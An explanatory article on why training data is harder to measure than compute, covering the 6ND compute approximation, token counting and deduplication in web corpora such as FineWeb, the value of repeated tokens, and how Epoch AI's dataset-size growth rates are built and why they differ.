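# Why training data is harder to measure than compute, and how dataset growth is tracked

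## The three inputs to AI progress and why compute is the easiest to count

Forecasters usually attribute progress in artificial intelligence (AI) to growth in three inputs: compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the arithmetic computers do to train a system. Data is the material the system learns from, which for a language model is mostly text. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into a working system, and better algorithms need less compute to reach the same performance.

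OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis of the largest training runs up to that time, used this division but studied only compute, because algorithms and data are difficult to track, whereas compute is "unusually quantifiable". *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), also from OpenAI, instead grouped data with compute as easier to quantify than algorithmic progress. It studied image recognition on ImageNet, a fixed collection of pictures that anyone could count. Most forecasts now depend on language models, and outsiders can't count the training data in the same way when a model is trained on an unpublished selection of the web.

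The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts annual growth at about 5x for the training compute of the most compute-intensive models, 2.5x for training datasets and roughly 2–6x for algorithmic efficiency. The compute figure has much firmer support than the other two because compute is measured in the same unit for every model and the total can be estimated in two separate ways.

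### Tokens, parameters and operations

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It reads text as tokens, which are often parts of words, and predicts which token comes next. Training means showing the model text, measuring how far its predictions are from the actual next tokens, and adjusting the parameters to reduce the error. Researchers call the average error over many tokens the loss.

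Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or one multiplication of two numbers, while FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations per second. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) defines "algorithmic FLOPs" as the operations that a model's mathematics requires, whatever chip performs them. Because this count doesn't depend on hardware, a network from 2012 and a network from 2026 can be compared on the same chart.

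Training has two main stages. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its Llama 3.1 models, defines pre-training as training a model at massive scale on a simple task such as predicting the next word. Post-training covers all later training, which tunes the model to follow instructions, match human preferences and improve at particular skills such as coding.

A standard approximation connects compute to the other two quantities:

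C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens seen in training, including repeats. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derived the factor of six from the structure of the transformer, the network design that Llama and most other language models use. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so making a prediction takes about 2N FLOP. Working backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as much, 4N. The total is about 6N per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

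Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and saw 15.6 trillion tokens in pre-training:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Meta may well have used the same formula.

The 6ND approximation leaves out some computation, mainly attention, the part of a transformer that compares tokens with one another. Attention needs more compute per token as the text the model has in view gets longer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, ignored attention on the ground that it typically uses less than 10% of the total compute. NVIDIA's benchmarking figure for Llama 3.1 405B is consistent with this. It is 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for one training sequence of 8,192 tokens, about 9% more than 6ND gives.

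For mixture-of-experts models, N has to be the number of active parameters, because only some of the parameters are used for any given token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on curating multilingual training text, follows this rule in a table of compute estimates for open models. The table also shows that C is a poor guide to D when N is unknown. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B, but its training used about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a twentieth of the larger model's compute.

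### The same total from the hardware side

The second route needs neither the parameter count nor the token count:

C ≈ number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its theoretical peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Chips spend part of their time waiting for memory or for one another. The research organisation Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30–50% in *Estimation*, the methods page for its public database of AI models. It prefers to count operations where it can, because estimating compute from hardware often involves guessing the utilisation.

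The two routes can be checked against each other for Llama 3.1 405B. Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that reproduces Meta's figures for the whole family, lists 30.84 million chip-hours on NVIDIA's H100 for the 405B model. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. With the usual range of utilisation, these two figures give a total between 3.3 × 10²⁵ and 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta also reports that each chip achieved about 400 trillion FLOP/s during the main stage of training, which narrows the estimate to 4.4 × 10²⁵, about 17% above the figure from 6ND. The surplus could come from hours lost to hardware failures, of which Meta logged hundreds, or from post-training. The published numbers are not enough to determine the cause, but a 17% gap hardly matters for a quantity that grows fivefold in a year.

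OpenAI made the same comparison in 2018 for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Counting operations gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, and estimating from chip time gave 0.0058. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Most cases were less straightforward, and OpenAI aimed only to be correct within a factor of two to three.

Another advantage of the hardware route is that chips, electricity and money leave traces outside the laboratory. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of growth rates, tracks several of them. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5x a year, the largest known data centre has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, and the cost of training grows 3.5x a year. These figures allow a rough check of the compute trend. If spending on a training run grows 3.5x a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance as the year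 before, compute should grow by 3.5 × 1.49, or about 5.2x a year, close to the 5x that Epoch AI gets by estimating models one at a time. The check is not fully independent, since cost estimates start from mostly the same published hardware details, and the rates may cover different years. Nobody can run even this rough a check on a private dataset, because copying a web page costs almost nothing and creates no sales record.

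Epoch AI counts every operation equally in this common unit, whatever the precision of the numbers involved. An H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a laboratory that switches to 8-bit operations can get up to twice the FLOP from the same chips, and Epoch AI counts the increase as growth in compute.

### Growth factors, doubling times and the 5x trend

Some authors report growth as a yearly factor and others as a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, then after t months it has grown by g^(t/12). Setting this equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time in months:

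t = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

For a yearly growth factor of g = 5, the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or 5.2 months. Conversely, a doubling time of t months means a yearly growth factor of 2^(12/t).

Small differences in g compound quickly. Five years of growth at 4x multiplies compute by 1,024, while five years at 5x multiplies it by 3,125. Bengio and colleagues accordingly expect roughly 3,000 times today's compute by 2030 if the trend holds. In the same chapter, they say forecasts suggest that 125-fold growth by 2030 is possible without hitting hard limits, which equals only three years at 5x. To interpret either number, a reader needs to know its starting year and whether it extends the trend or allows for obstacles.

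The growth rate has changed considerably since 2018. OpenAI found that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, for a total increase of 300,000x. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that this trend ended around the time OpenAI published it, because the largest runs grew by less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with the roughly ten implied by the old rate. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) repeated OpenAI's analysis with more than 120 models instead of roughly 15 and found a doubling time closer to six months. In that dataset, the very large models trained by big companies since about 2015 followed a separate, slower trend. A later Epoch AI analysis of models that ranked among the top ten by compute at release cites growth of 4–5x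 a year after 2018. The dashboard now gives 5x a year since 2020 for frontier language models, with an increase of about 10,000x over the whole period.

| Estimate | Models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2012–2018 | about 15 prominent results | 3.4 months | about 11.5x |
| Epoch AI, from 2010 | milestone systems | about 6 months | about 4x |
| Epoch AI, from about 2015 | large-scale systems only | about 10 months | about 2.3x |
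| Epoch AI, from 2020 | top five language models | 5.2 months | 5x |

Much of this spread comes from the choice of models and years. The way of counting barely changed, since Epoch AI took both of its methods from OpenAI. So even for compute, a growth rate applies only to the models it was measured on. The "5x a year" figure describes the largest language models since 2020 and may not hold for smaller systems or other decades.

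### How uncertain the compute figures are

Meta published everything that the Llama calculation needs. Developers of closed models often do not, so outsiders estimate the compute for those models. Epoch AI grades each entry in its database by its 90% confidence interval, which is within a factor of 3 for "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is "speculative" because it depends on second-hand reports of the training time and hardware. If compute grows 5x a year, a factor of 31 is a little over two years of growth.

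When too little is known about a model's architecture, data and hardware to use either method, Epoch AI can estimate its compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's score. This assumes that the unknown model used its compute about as efficiently as the others did. If it had better algorithms or better data, the estimate will be too high. Epoch AI advises against using such estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, because the reasoning would be circular. Bengio and colleagues say only that the largest training runs have "likely" passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

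Large errors in compute estimates have a limited effect on a growth rate measured over many years. If every recent estimate were three times too high while those from six years earlier were right, the corrected yearly growth factor would be about 4.2x instead of 5x, which is noticeable but wouldn't overturn a forecast. A smaller error could have a larger effect over a short period, so claims that compute growth has recently sped up or slowed down deserve more suspicion than the long-run rate.

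Epoch AI's 2022 dataset covers only the final training run of each system, because researchers rarely report the compute they used for earlier experiments. According to Bengio and colleagues, research and development accounts for most of AI companies' spending on compute. They also describe post-training as a growing source of improvement, but 6ND omits it when D counts only pre-training tokens. The 5x trend therefore measures the size of the largest training runs well, but not companies' total compute use.

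### Data is already inside compute

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a formula, often known by the name of their model Chinchilla, for how the loss depends on parameters and tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and lower is better. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, since even a perfect reader of English cannot always guess the next word. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for having seen a finite number of tokens. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to many training runs. If only N grows, the parameter penalty shrinks towards zero but the data penalty stays the same, so a developer who wants steady improvement has to increase both N and D. As *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) notes, the formula describes models trained for a single pass through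 their data. In a single pass, the number of tokens seen equals the number of unique tokens, but it becomes larger when a model reads its data more than once.

A developer with a fixed compute budget C picks the N and D that minimise L subject to 6ND = C. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that if the best number of parameters grows as C^a, the best number of tokens must therefore grow as C^(1−a). Estimates of this split have differed widely. Kaplan and colleagues found that tokens should grow only as C^0.27, so 5x the compute would call for about 1.5x the tokens. Meta's experiments for Llama 3 gave an exponent of 0.53, so 5x the compute would call for about 2.3x the tokens and 2.1x the parameters. Meta's fit suggested 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens for its budget, close to the model it trained.

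This exposes a common error in forecasting. Someone who reads that compute grows 5x a year and datasets 2.5x may multiply the two and conclude that the inputs together grow 12.5x. But D is one of the factors of C. Because C ≈ 6ND, the growth factor of compute is the growth factor of parameters times the growth factor of tokens seen, and if compute grows 5x while tokens grow 2.5x, parameters grow 2x. The 2.5x is a part of the 5x, and multiplying them counts data twice. (The split is only illustrative, since the two published rates come from different sets of models and the size of a dataset is not always the number of tokens seen.)

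Adding tokens also helps little when compute stays fixed. Doubling the tokens then requires halving the parameters, and near the best split the gain from one roughly cancels the loss from the other. Meta observed that performance near this split varies less as compute budgets grow, so its largest model was fairly insensitive to small shifts between size and tokens. Better text, however, can improve a model at the same N and D. A forecaster can count that gain separately from compute growth, provided that the estimate of algorithmic progress does not already include it.

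## What counts as one unit of training data

Converting a published dataset size to D in the formula C ≈ 6ND, the number of tokens seen in training, takes some investigation. The published figure might be in words or bytes, include text that the developer later discarded, or count the same article twenty times. Some of these differences are larger than the 2.5x annual growth in training datasets that Bengio and colleagues report.

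### Pictures, timesteps, bytes and tokens

The obvious unit of training data depends on what a system learns from. For image recognition it is the picture, but even pictures can be counted in more than one way. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled pictures and went through them about 90 times, so it processed about 108 million pictures in total. Its developers also cropped and mirrored the pictures at random. They calculated that this enlarged the training set by a factor of 2,048, to about 2.5 billion, though they acknowledged that the extra examples depended heavily on one another. One could defend any of these three figures as the size of AlexNet's training data.

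Game-playing systems learn from timesteps, which are single moments of play. DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent trained on 50 million frames by DeepMind's count, but the games had displayed 200 million, because the agent saw only every fourth frame. There is no way to convert between timesteps, pictures and sentences, which is a problem for Epoch AI's database because it covers all three.

Common measures of text include words and bytes. Words are easy to understand, but they are harder to count in Chinese and Thai, which don't put spaces between them, and a line of program code contains few of them. Bytes, the units of computer storage, work for any language, although the number depends on the file format. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project for comparing ways of filtering web text, lists the compressed size of its raw pool as 340 terabytes.

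Developers of language models mostly measure training data in tokens, the pieces that a program called a tokenizer cuts text into. A tokenizer usually has a fixed vocabulary of pieces, built by merging characters that often appear side by side. A larger vocabulary allows longer pieces, so the same text yields fewer tokens. Meta reports that the Llama 3 tokenizer averages 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English, up from 3.17 for Llama 2. If the same averages held for all the training text, the 15.6 trillion tokens of Llama 3.1 405B would have come to about 19.4 trillion with the older tokenizer. The chips would actually have done about 24% more arithmetic to train on the same amount of text.

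The same tokenizer can also produce different token counts for the same text. Some developers randomly split words into smaller pieces so that repeated text is tokenized slightly differently on each pass. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, point out that the same bytes then produce more tokens and require more compute. They report a model's error per byte, which stays comparable when the number of tokens changes.

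A filter can remove much of a dataset's text while barely changing the number of documents. In *The German Commons* (2025), a collection of openly licensed German text, filtering kept 99.68% of the Wikipedia articles but only 50.77% of their tokens. Published pipelines also don't always use the same unit throughout. *Dolma* (2024), the documentation of an open English corpus, reports one round of duplicate removal in web pages, another in characters, and the resulting text in tokens, so a reader can't multiply the percentages to find how much the corpus shrank.

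### One web corpus from crawl to dataset

Most large text datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots taken since 2007. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) cleaned 96 of these snapshots in stages and published the token counts for most stages in *The FineWeb Datasets*.

The first step is to extract the readable text from a web page and leave out the menus and buttons. Programs that do this differ in what they keep. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) compares two of them on the same 13 snapshots, with the same filters applied and duplicates removed. One produced 994 billion tokens and the other 1,380 billion. Without the usual rules for discarding bad text, the second figure rose to 1,804 billion.

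After extracting the text, Penedo and colleagues removed adult sites, pages that a classifier did not recognise as English, and pages full of repetition. About 36 trillion tokens remained, counted with OpenAI's GPT-2 tokenizer.

Penedo and colleagues then removed duplicates, which are common in web data because of mirror sites, pages made from templates, and pages that Common Crawl has visited year after year. They broke each document into overlapping runs of five words, turned these into short numerical fingerprints, and treated documents with enough matching fingerprints as duplicates. They chose settings meant to catch documents at least 75% alike, and kept one document at random from each group of duplicates.

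The amount of text left after this step depends on how widely one looks for copies. Removing copies across all 96 snapshots left 4 trillion tokens, while removing them only within each snapshot left 20 trillion, because a page that didn't change for years could be kept once per snapshot.

Models trained on a sample of the 4 trillion tokens did hardly better than models trained with all the duplicates left in. To find out why, Penedo and colleagues examined a snapshot from 2013 that had lost about 90% of its text in the wide comparison. They trained one model on the text that remained and another on the text they had removed, after taking out the duplicates within it, and the model trained on the removed text did better. They had started with the newest snapshot and worked backwards, so they kept a page from 2013 only if no later snapshot contained a near copy, and much of what they kept was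 adverts and badly formatted lists of keywords.

They therefore continued with the 20 trillion tokens. Further rules, such as dropping documents in which few lines end with punctuation, reduced these to the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb. For a second dataset, FineWeb-Edu, they kept only pages that looked educational. They had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, then trained a small classifier to predict the grades. The pages it scored 3 or higher came to 1.3 trillion tokens. These still include copies from different snapshots, and Su and colleagues estimate that FineWeb-Edu has only 0.2 trillion tokens without near-duplicates.

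| Stage | Trillion tokens | Share of first row |
|---|---|---|
| English text after basic filtering | 36 | 100% |
| Without duplicates inside each snapshot | 20 | 56% |
| FineWeb, after further rules | 15 | 42% |
| FineWeb-Edu, after the educational filter | 1.3 | 3.6% |
| FineWeb-Edu without near-duplicates across snapshots | 0.2 | 0.6% |

Every row describes the same crawl, but the first and last differ by a factor of 180, which is more than five years of growth at 2.5x a year.

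Like FineWeb-Edu, DCLM, the filtered dataset from the *DataComp-LM* project, contains many duplicates. It has 3.8 trillion tokens, of which Su and colleagues estimate about 1.0 trillion are unique. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) puts the lightly filtered pool behind DCLM at 24 trillion tokens, many of them in near-duplicates, so filtering did not introduce the copies. The Nemotron-CC dataset has 6.3 trillion tokens. Of these, 4.4 trillion are original text without duplicates, and a language model generated the other 1.9 trillion, mostly by rewriting web pages. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), on a later NVIDIA model, adds 2.1 trillion tokens of rephrased web pages to its "unique" tokens, so text counted as unique may not have been written by a person.

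### From the dataset to the tokens seen

Developers usually mix a finished web corpus with code, books, papers and encyclopaedias, and decide how often the model trains on each source. OpenAI documented this well for GPT-3, whose five sources held 499 billion tokens in total. The model was trained on 300 billion tokens. Training covered Wikipedia about 3.4 times but only 44% of the text from Common Crawl. Without the repeats, the model was trained on roughly 240 billion different tokens. Any of these three totals could reasonably describe how much data GPT-3 had, but only the 300 billion belongs in the compute estimate 6ND.

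A training run can also end before it has covered the whole dataset. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open language models, describes a main mixture of 5.93 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on all of it once, while the 32-billion-parameter model stopped at 5.5 trillion tokens. Both then trained on a second mixture, of 100 billion tokens, that repeated some of the best text from the first.

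If a dataset contains near-duplicates, a model can be trained on much the same text several times in less than one pass. When Su and colleagues compared web datasets, they trained each model on 1 trillion tokens and took 73% of them from the dataset under test. For FineWeb-Edu, that was 730 billion of its 1.3 trillion tokens, or a little over half a pass. But if FineWeb-Edu has only 200 billion tokens of distinct text, the model was trained on each piece of it between three and four times on average.

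### What a repeated token is worth

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that the Chinchilla formula assumes a single pass through the data, so it predicts the same loss for D fresh tokens as for D tokens from repeated passes over a small corpus. Bryant's *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) raises the same objection and tests a replacement formula on language, vision and scientific problems.

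Muennighoff and colleagues made the best-known attempt to put a price on repetition, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They trained about 400 models, the largest with 9 billion parameters and the longest runs on 900 billion tokens, and varied both the compute budget and the number of passes. At a fixed compute budget, up to four passes over the same text gave almost the same loss as fresh text. Further passes helped less and less. To describe this, they fitted a formula that converts a repeated dataset into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

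D' = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. In the formula, the value of rereading decays exponentially. After R repeats, one more token of old text is worth e^(−R/R*) of a fresh token, which is 1 at the start and about 0.37 after 15 repeats. These contributions add up to the second term, which can never exceed U·R*, so rereading can't make a dataset worth more than about 16 times its own size.

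With 1 trillion unique tokens, four passes mean three repeats, so D' = 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−3/15)), or about 3.7 trillion. Forty passes mean 39 repeats, which gives about 15 trillion.

| Passes | Tokens seen | Worth in fresh tokens | Worth per token seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 trillion | 1.97 trillion | 98% |
| 4 | 4 trillion | 3.7 trillion | 93% |
| 16 | 16 trillion | 10.5 trillion | 66% |
| 40 | 40 trillion | 14.9 trillion | 37% |

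A token still takes as much compute on the fortieth pass as on the first, so the training run in the last row uses enough compute for 40 trillion tokens but gets only the benefit that 15 trillion unrepeated tokens would give.

### Revisions to the 2023 formula

In the 2023 formula, the benefit of rereading levels off but never turns into harm. Real models that reread a small dataset too often begin to memorise it and get worse at predicting new text, which is called overfitting. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that Muennighoff and colleagues knew about overfitting and left most of the overfitted runs out of their fit.

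Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters and, in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for repeated data to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest version the penalty is P·R·N/U, where P is a fitted constant, R is the number of repeats, and N/U is the number of parameters per unique token. Repeating data still helps by raising the number of tokens seen, but each repeat adds to the penalty, and it adds most for a large model on a small dataset. Even this simple version fitted the 2023 data better than the 2023 formula did, with runs of up to 64 passes included.

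They also trained the models that the competing formulas recommended, which is a harder test than fitting old results. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the 2023 formula called for 950 million parameters and seven passes. The fullest version of the new one called for 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The second model had a perplexity of 17.7 against 19.3 for the first. (Perplexity is another way to express the loss, and lower is better.)

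Chai and Xiong estimated the value of repeated tokens directly from measured losses. For each model size, they recorded the loss after a single pass over different amounts of fresh text, then looked up how much fresh text would have given the same loss as each run with repeats. A token in a second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens, which agrees with the 2023 result. But the average value of a repeated token fell to one half after four or five passes for models that saw up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter, compared with about 25 under the 2023 formula. About a quarter of the repeated runs that had a single-pass counterpart on the same text ended up worse than that counterpart, which cannot happen under the 2023 formula.

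The models in that main experiment had at most 361 million parameters, so the exact thresholds may not hold for a model a thousand times larger. The more lasting finding is probably that the value of a repeat depends on the model's size and the order of the data as well as on the text. With the dataset held fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Going over the same chunk several times in a row also worked worse than spreading the repeats out.

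The method of training also mattered. Kim and colleagues asked how to get the most from 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. Repeating the text and enlarging the model both led to overfitting. They then increased weight decay, a setting that discourages memorising by keeping parameters small, to as much as 30 times its usual strength, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the result. That estimate extrapolates to infinitely many models of infinite size, from a dataset tens of thousands of times smaller than Llama 3.1's, so it would be rash to use a factor of five in a forecast. Still, the result suggests that R* = 15 is specific to one way of training. Lovelace and colleagues found a similar but more modest effect, with strong weight decay cutting their overfitting penalty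 by about 70%.

### Why a smaller dataset can train a better model

Fresh tokens differ in value as well. A model learns little from another cookie notice or list of keywords, but training on each of their tokens takes as much compute as training on a token from a textbook. A run with enough compute for 350 billion tokens can't use all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, so its developer is better off picking 350 billion good ones.

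FineWeb-Edu is what remained after the filter removed more than 90% of FineWeb. Penedo and colleagues ran this comparison with models of 1.71 billion parameters. The model trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb scored 33% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and the one trained on as many tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%.

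Strict filtering helps most in short training runs. In runs of 1 trillion tokens, Su and colleagues got an MMLU score of 59.0 from a selection of 1.1 trillion tokens and 53.0 from the full 6.3 trillion of Nemotron-CC, though nearly half of the selection was synthetic text, so filtering alone may not explain the gain. For a run of 15 trillion tokens, they needed 7.2 trillion from the web crawl and would have had to repeat the small selection six or seven times. They used a weighted version of the full dataset instead, and their model scored 70.3 on MMLU, against 65.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the same size trained on as many tokens. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison by Goyal and colleagues that also concluded that the benefit of filtering depends on the compute budget.

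The benefit depends on the test, too. Penedo and colleagues found that the FineWeb-Edu model was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and program code, while the FineWeb model was better on Reddit, Twitter and the web at large. Su and colleagues compared FineWeb-Edu with a more loosely filtered version about four times its size. The strict version did slightly better on MMLU (42.9 against 42.4) and clearly worse on HellaSwag, a test of how everyday situations continue (70.7 against 75.4). Both averaged 53.2 over ten tests. Weighting tokens by quality would therefore require first choosing which uses to judge quality by.

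A developer can also waste FLOPs on spam or a badly designed network. Forecasters handle this by counting every operation and using a separate efficiency term for how well the developer used them. This works because the count doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the result. Each multiplication adds one to the total, even if it is useless or repeated. Dataset size does depend on judgment, because developers remove spam, near-copies and uneducational pages, and those who filter more strictly report smaller datasets. If stricter filtering improved a developer's data one year, a forecaster who treats dataset size as an input to AI progress would record a decline for that year.

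## How Epoch AI builds the dataset-size series, and why growth rates differ

Most published growth rates for training data come from Epoch AI's public database of AI models. Our World in Data charts the dataset-size series for general readers in *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*, and the investment firm BOND used it in a widely read slide deck. The growth rate of 2.5x a year in Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* probably also comes from Epoch AI's work.

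Published growth rates for language models' training datasets range from 1.7x to 3.7x a year. Over five years, the lower rate would make datasets 14 times larger and the higher one nearly 700 times larger. Most of the gap comes from the choice of models and years, and some from how individual dataset sizes got into the database.

### From a paper to a database entry

Epoch AI runs a weekly automated Google search for newly released models, and staff add others by hand, according to its *Data on AI Models*. Older entries came from literature reviews, conference proceedings and outside suggestions. The database now has 3,731 models, according to its documentation, and Epoch AI marks 1,128 of them as notable.

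Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it improved on the best result on a recognised benchmark, has over 1,000 citations, had over a million monthly users, was historically significant, or cost over a million dollars to train. The *Epoch Database Guide*, from early 2024, doesn't list the cost criterion. Adding it may have made the trend in dataset size steeper. A 2012 model with a tiny dataset could qualify through citations, but few models from that time could qualify on cost, and the recent models that do were usually trained on trillions of tokens.

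Contributors then record the dataset's size, which under the guide is the number of distinct datapoints, not multiplied by the number of passes over the data. For a language model the datapoint is a word, and for translation contributors count only the words in the input language. Papers on language models mostly report tokens, so contributors have to convert them to words, usually by assuming that a trillion tokens of English make about 750 billion words.

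Epoch AI records the number of passes in a separate field, but has filled it in for only 22% of models. For the rest, a reader who wants the number of tokens seen in training has to consult the paper.

If a paper doesn't give a dataset size, Epoch AI may still be able to infer one. One way is to solve the formula C ≈ 6ND for the amount of training data (D), using estimates of compute (C) and parameter count (N). A notes field records the reasoning behind values that aren't obvious.

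Epoch AI then gives each record one of the confidence labels described earlier, from "confident" to "speculative". A single label covers compute, parameters and dataset size, and it is based on whichever is least certain, which Epoch AI says is typically compute. Readers therefore can't tell from a "speculative" label how uncertain the dataset size is. Even a "confident" estimate can be off by a factor of 3, which is more than a year of growth at 2.5x a year.

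Before an entry is published, a reviewer checks whether its values look reasonable compared with those of similar models. Under the guide, reviewers don't need to redo the calculations.

### From entries to a growth rate

Dataset sizes range from thousands of words to tens of trillions, so analysts work with their logarithms. If D is the size of a dataset and t is the model's publication date in years, they fit a straight line:

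log₁₀ D = a + b·t

The slope b is the growth in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The yearly growth factor is 10^b, and the doubling time is about 3.6/b months.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes this procedure in the most detail. Its 2024 revision uses the roughly 80 large language models in Epoch AI's database that came from papers published between 2010 and 2024. The fitted slope was 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, so datasets grew 2.4x a year (10^0.38) and doubled in size every 9.5 months.

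They estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the list of models, with repeats allowed, and refitting the line to each. The 95% interval was 0.27 to 0.48 OOM a year, or 1.9x to 3.0x. The interval measures how much the estimate depends on which of the listed models are in the sample. It doesn't account for errors in the recorded sizes, or for models left off the list because nobody outside the company knows their size.

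### The published rates side by side

The first version of the series, from 2022, went back to 1990 and showed language datasets growing by 0.23 orders of magnitude a year. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) says that datasets for training large language models double every eight months. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives annual growth as 260% on one slide and 250% on another, crediting both to Epoch AI's data from May 2025. Epoch AI's own page on dataset sizes gives the highest rate, 3.7x a year.

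| Source | Period | Sample | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version of the series | 1990–2022 | 79 language systems | 1.7x | 16 months |
| Villalobos and colleagues | 2010–2024 | about 80 large language models | 2.4x | 9.5 months |
| Bengio and colleagues | current trend in 2026 | training datasets | 2.5x | 9 months |
| Stanford HAI | current trend in 2025 | large language models | 2.8x | 8 months |
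| BOND | 2010–2025 | notable language models | 3.5x or 3.6x | 6.5 months |
| Epoch AI | 2010–2025 | 199 language models | 3.7x | 6.4 months |

The 1.7x figure is low mainly because it averages growth over 32 years. The data suggested that growth had been faster since about 2014, but the analysts weren't confident of this because they had only 79 systems. The same project found slower growth for images, about 0.1 orders of magnitude (1.3x) a year, so a general rate for "AI training data" would depend on the mix of domains.

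The 2.5x in the *International AI Safety Report* is practically indistinguishable from the 2.4x in Villalobos and colleagues' paper. That paper is the most likely source, though the figure could also come from Epoch AI's trends dashboard, which used to have an entry for the size of language datasets. If the two rates share a source, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

BOND's slides report growth of 250% a year, which means that datasets become 3.5 times as large each year. This is easy to misread as 2.5 times, which happens to match the figure in the Safety Report. The slides also use different units, with words on one and tokens on the other.

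The gap between 2.4x and 3.7x is still unexplained. Both rates are measured from 2010 using Epoch AI's database, yet 3.7x is well above the 2.4x estimate's interval of 1.9x to 3.0x. The extra year of data adds too little to a fifteen-year trend to account for the difference.

### Why 3.7x is not the growth of the largest datasets

Epoch AI publishes a table of the language models it used to estimate that training datasets grow 3.7x a year, covering September 2010 to August 2025. A least-squares line fitted to the logarithms of all 199 dataset sizes, with every model weighted equally, also gives 3.7x a year. The published rate therefore almost certainly describes the average language model in the table, including the small ones.

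Small models greatly affect the measured growth rate because they have nearly disappeared from the table. In 2017, ten of the sixteen models had datasets of 2 million datapoints or fewer. Several of their names include "WT2", for WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles that researchers used to compare network designs. Larger texts were available, and Google Brain and its collaborators trained a translation model on 130 billion words that same year. By 2024, the smallest dataset in the table had 1.5 trillion datapoints.

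| | 2017 | 2024 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in the table | 16 | 19 | |
| Median dataset | 2 million | 7.6 trillion | 8.7x |
| Largest dataset | 130 billion | 18 trillion | 2.0x |

The median grew more than four times as fast per year as the maximum. Part of the median's growth comes from a change in what makes a language model notable. In 2017, a clever design tested on a small text could count as the state of the art, but by 2024 the state-of-the-art models were general-purpose ones trained on much of the web.

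Fitting the line only to models published since 2020 makes the problem worse. The line then rises by about 6x a year, because the table includes many academic models trained on 100 million words in 2020 and 2021, but none in 2024 and 2025. The apparent acceleration in data growth from 3.7x to 6x a year reflects the disappearance of these small experiments from the table.

Villalobos and colleagues kept only large language models. This probably removed most of these experiments, which would explain their lower rate. Their sample is better for forecasting the largest training runs.

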